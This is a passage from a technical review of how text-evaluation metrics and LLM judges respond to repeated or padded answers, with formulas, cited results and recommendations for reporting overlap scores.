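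BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. It compares tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a synonym earns partial credit. For a candidate *c* and a reference *r*, precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{x \in c}\max_{y \in r}\cos(x,y), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{y \in r}\max_{x \in c}\cos(x,y)$$

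and F1 combines them as usual. Any number of candidate tokens can match the same reference token. Suppose that identical tokens have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0.5. Without punctuation, the last three repeats in PaLM 2's answer then raise precision from 0.88 to 0.91 and leave recall at 0.75, so F1 rises from 0.81 to 0.82. This is the effect that Song and colleagues described, in a metric other than the three they used. The gain is tiny, though, and real embeddings vary with context, so it could disappear in practice.

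BERTScore can also favor repetitive output from real models. In *RAP*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied the *repetition penalty*, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. For one small model, Phi-3-mini, BERTScore on MS MARCO questions was highest (0.264) with the penalty off, when 6.07% of the text was repetition. A mild penalty removed nearly all the repetition but lowered BERTScore by 0.003.

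BARTScore works differently. It uses a language model called BART to measure how probable one text is, given another. The precision version averages the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens given the reference, and the recall version does the reverse. If a candidate has *n* tokens with an average log-probability of *a*, and someone adds *m* repeated tokens with an average of *b*, the new precision score is

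$$\frac{na + mb}{n+m}$$

which is higher than *a* whenever *b* is. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict, so *b* usually is higher.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* by adding 10, 20 or 30 copies of the last four words to good human-written texts. One altered text ends "dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur." Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

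| Metric | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore F-measure, translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
| BARTScore precision, summaries | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore recall, summaries | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

For summaries, precision rose as if the typical token's probability had risen from 6.6% to 23.4%. Recall hardly changed, because the copies don't make the reference any easier to predict. With a second version of BART, ten copies lowered the translation score slightly, and twenty raised it to just above its original value.

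BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, gave the original the best score but scored thirty copies higher than ten. Two scores based on perplexity, where lower is better, also improved with repetition. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 21.81 to 8.08 with thirty copies, and a similar score from RoBERTa fell from 2.64 to 1.87.

He and colleagues do not list BERTScore among the metrics that fail this test, and BLEU passed all their translation tests. But they altered good texts, not wrong answers. A wrong answer usually starts with a lower average probability than a good text, so repeated tokens could raise its BARTScore more.

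Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would remove the reward for repetition, since every extra token can only lower the total. He et al. tested this on a related trick, submitting a whole news article as its own summary. The article scored higher than the human summary with averaging (−0.37 versus −1.38) but lower with totals (−166 versus −83). However, totals favor summaries that are too short.

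### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the question and one or two answers, often with a reference or a list of criteria, and gives a rating or picks the better answer. It doesn't use a scoring formula, so researchers have to measure the effect of repetition rather than calculate it.

Some early language-model judges rewarded repetition. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list before the original. The longer answers contained nothing new, but GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each rated them better in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. However, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

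Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges still favor longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The study's bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, took ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice. Five judges appear in both studies.

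| Judge | Bias toward padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

(One passage in *Judging the Judges* says that all five judges preferred the shorter versions, which these scores contradict.)

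Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including models released in spring 2026, and concluded that the bias toward length is now small. But in ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be more complete or may just ramble, and a correlation mixes these cases together. Soumik's pairs separate padding from quality, so they are better evidence about padding, though 50 pairs is a small sample. The same five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs where the shorter one was missing its ending, so a judge can recognize when extra length is useful and still reward padding.

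Judges that also take images as input have the same problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers.

None of these recent tests uses plain repetition, but *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) came closer by inserting redundant text after every sentence of answers to scientific questions. Judges then rated the answers' conciseness from 1 to 5. Other edits damaged correctness, relevance and six other qualities. Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge model, generally gave scores that were far too high. It even gave more than 4 for correctness to answers with sports news inserted.

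Training this judge on ratings of normal answers made it more generous, and training it only on damaged answers made it too harsh. Training it on a mixture worked, and it gave heavily damaged answers about 1 and lightly damaged ones about 3. But D'Souza and colleagues had set those scores as targets, and the test used the same kinds of damage as the training, so a judge trained this way might still miss other kinds of repetition.

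### How well judges agree with people

A method that resists repetition is still not useful if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Overlap metrics and learned metrics both did this poorly for long answers in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers. ROUGE matched the experts' choices 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%. Always choosing the longer answer matched them 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time.

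LLM judges are a large improvement for some questions. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers from seven models. The raters considered whether each answer was correct and whether it was informative without too much redundancy. The table shows rank correlations with their ratings.

| Method | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | ANTIQUE (open-ended questions) | WikiEval (factual questions) |
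|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The judge is far better on open-ended questions, where good answers can take many forms. On WikiEval it is slightly worse than ROUGE-L, which costs almost nothing to run. (These figures seem to pool the seven models' answers. Within single models, ROUGE-L's correlation on ANTIQUE averages about +0.06, so part of the negative figure comes from differences between models.)

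Xian and colleagues also found that the judges rarely gave long answers low scores, while people sometimes did. ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores fell as answers got longer. A repetitive answer might therefore score lower on ROUGE-L because of its length but higher with a judge.

Newer methods show a similar improvement on image captions. *DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on pairs of captions for photographs, drawings and diagrams, where guessing would pick the caption that people preferred 50% of the time. BLEU-4 picked it in 57.1% of pairs, CIDEr in 64.6%, BERTScore in 69.1% and a GPT-4o judge in 81.0%.

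Some judges are much better than others at identifying correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, where each pair of responses has an objectively correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 95.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini, the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, did so 67.6% of the time, although it had no reference answers in this test. After correction for chance agreement, the two scored 0.88 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

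### Measuring repetition directly

Another approach keeps the existing metric and measures repetition separately. Huang and colleagues then combine the two in a score called Repetition-Aware Performance (RAP). Their program looks for text of at least five characters that occurs again immediately, with only spaces or punctuation in between. It also looks for runs of five or more spaces or punctuation marks. The *repetition ratio*, *RR*, is the number of repeated characters, not counting the first copy, divided by the total number of characters. If *P* is the ordinary score, then

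$$\text{RAP} = P \cdot (1-RR)^3$$

In their example, the question is what currency Panama uses, and the model answers "Panamanian Balboa. United States Dollar. United States Dollar......". Both currencies are correct, so accuracy is 100%. The second "United States Dollar" adds 20 repeated characters, and the surplus periods add 5. The answer has 67 characters, so *RR* is 25/67, or 0.373, and RAP is 0.627³, or 24.63%.

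The cubic formula harshly penalizes saying one correct thing twice. A fully correct answer with 21% repeated text scores about the same as a half-correct answer with no repetition.

Huang and colleagues chose the cube after comparing five penalties. For each one, they used RAP to tune the models' repetition penalty, then subtracted the percentage drop in performance from the percentage drop in repetition. The cube did best on all three datasets. This comparison treats a 10% drop in repetition as worth a 10% drop in performance, but readers may not weigh the two equally.

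The formula does what Song and colleagues might have wanted when applied to PaLM 2's answer. If we count as in the Panama example, the last three copies of "Elaboration" make up 33 of 106 characters, which reduces the ROUGE-L score from 0.42 to 0.14. But suppose the correct answer to a similar question is "Elaboration, Elaboration, Elaboration, Antithesis". A model that gives exactly this answer gets a RAP score of 17%. If the model numbers the items, the numerals separate the copies, so the program detects no repetition and the score is 100%.

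The program also misses repetition that is not immediate, such as an answer that keeps returning to the cost of protecting electronics. Counting repeated n-grams catches more of this. A common measure, *rep-4gram*, is the share of four-word sequences that occurred earlier in the text. In He and colleagues' test, it rose from 0.7% for the original paragraphs to 37.8% with thirty copies.

Measuring repetition in short answers requires shorter n-grams. Without punctuation, PaLM 2's answer has no repeated four-word sequence, because "Elaboration Elaboration Elaboration Elaboration" occurs only once. Its repetition rate for single tokens is 45% (5 of 11).

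Huang and colleagues designed RAP to tune the repetition penalty. A single number is convenient for that but much less suitable for grading models. A model that is always right but repeats itself could score 25%, and so could a concise model that is wrong three times out of four, even though a student or a patient would much rather have the first.

The penalty can also misrepresent how often a model repeats itself, because the program adds up the repeated characters across the whole dataset before applying it. With one prompt, only 3.8% of Gemma 1.1 7B's answers contained repetition, but the repeated text made up 91.53% of the total length, so the penalty would cut the model's score by more than 99.9%. With another prompt, about 30% of Llama 3 70B's answers contained repetition, but the repeated text made up only 1.29% of the total length, so the penalty would cut the score by less than 4%.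 Reporting correctness, the share of repetitive answers and the share of repeated text separately would avoid this confusion.

### Checking answers against a key

When a question has a definite answer, a grader can ignore the wording and check only the answer. For the rhetorical-relations question, the answer key has four labels, one for each paragraph. PaLM 2's answer earns at most one point out of four, however often it repeats "Elaboration".

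This protection depends on crediting each fact only once. Suppose a grader ignores the numbers and checks each label in the answer against the list of correct labels. Six of PaLM 2's eight labels are "Elaboration", so precision is 6/8, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.38. If the grader removes duplicates first, one of the three remaining labels is correct and F1 falls to 0.29. Repetition can also raise the score from programs that split an answer into claims and report the share that are true. An answer with one true and one false claim scores 50%, but stating the true claim three times raises the score to 75%. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but removing reworded ones requires a judge that recognizes when two claims mean the same thing.

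Answer keys also have limits when answers are long. Xian and colleagues scored answers to the ASQA questions by searching each one for the short correct answers. These scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, nearly as high as the 0.42 for the GPT-4o judge with ordinary instructions. Repetition can't raise such a score, because a second copy of a correct answer adds nothing. But a correct answer inside a false sentence still earns credit, and so does a list of every possible answer. Checking only the final answer to a calculation also can't detect faulty reasoning.

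If the question has no short answer, the answer key can be a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer must do. Another LLM judge often decides whether a response satisfies each item. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote 493 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair satisfying a rubric and the other breaking it. A small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, then graded each response separately.

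| Verdicts on the two responses | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |
| Accepted both responses | 21.7% |
| Rejected both responses | 22.7% |

This means about 60% of the individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rubric is of little use with a judge this inaccurate.

Larger judges do better, but adding more of them may not catch the remaining errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. On 84 cases where one decision model was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the answer labels in these cases may be wrong, but even then, a second automatic grader would rarely have disagreed with the first.

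Consistent verdicts don't prove that a judge is accurate either, because it can make the same mistake every time. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that ask for lists, a judge graded the same answers five times, and each model's total score stayed within 0.0017 of the reported one, but this doesn't rule out repeated mistakes. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly consistent verdicts yet strongly favored an answer because of its position in the prompt.

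### How to report overlap scores

Researchers will probably keep using overlap scores, if only to compare new results with old ones. The following steps would let readers see whether length or repetition explains a result.

1. Name the software, its version and the settings. For BLEU, this includes the tokenization, the smoothing and whether the score is pooled or averaged. For ROUGE-L, give β and say whether the program treated the answer as one sequence or as several sentences. For CIDEr, say whether it is the original or CIDEr-D and which texts supplied the rarity weights. Publish the answers too, so that others can score them again.

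2. Report the length of each model's answers next to the length of the references, separately for right and wrong answers. Do the same for repetition, using single words for short answers and four-word sequences for long ones. The references need a repetition rate too, because some correct answers repeat words.

3. Score some deliberately bad answers. Copy the question once and five times, to separate the effect of repetition from that of the question's vocabulary. Then write each model's answers twice, and separately pad them to the same length with unrelated words. If doubling the answers raises the average score and padding does not, repetition itself pays on this test. If both raise it equally, the metric is rewarding length.

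4. Have people who know the subject grade a random sample for correctness, without seeing the overlap scores or the models' names. With 200 answers per model, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points. With 62, the number of short-answer questions without context in NLPBench, it is about 12. That would still be enough to show that PaLM 2, at 37%, was well behind GPT-4, at 79%.

5. Before using an LLM judge for the remaining answers, compare its verdicts with the human grades and test it for bias. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to an answer, which makes it longer and worse, and checks whether the judge prefers the result. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses longer and shorter versions with the same content, which should get the same grade. For questions like those in NLPBench, the test set should also include wrong answers with repeated correct terms, since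 those are the answers that started the dispute.
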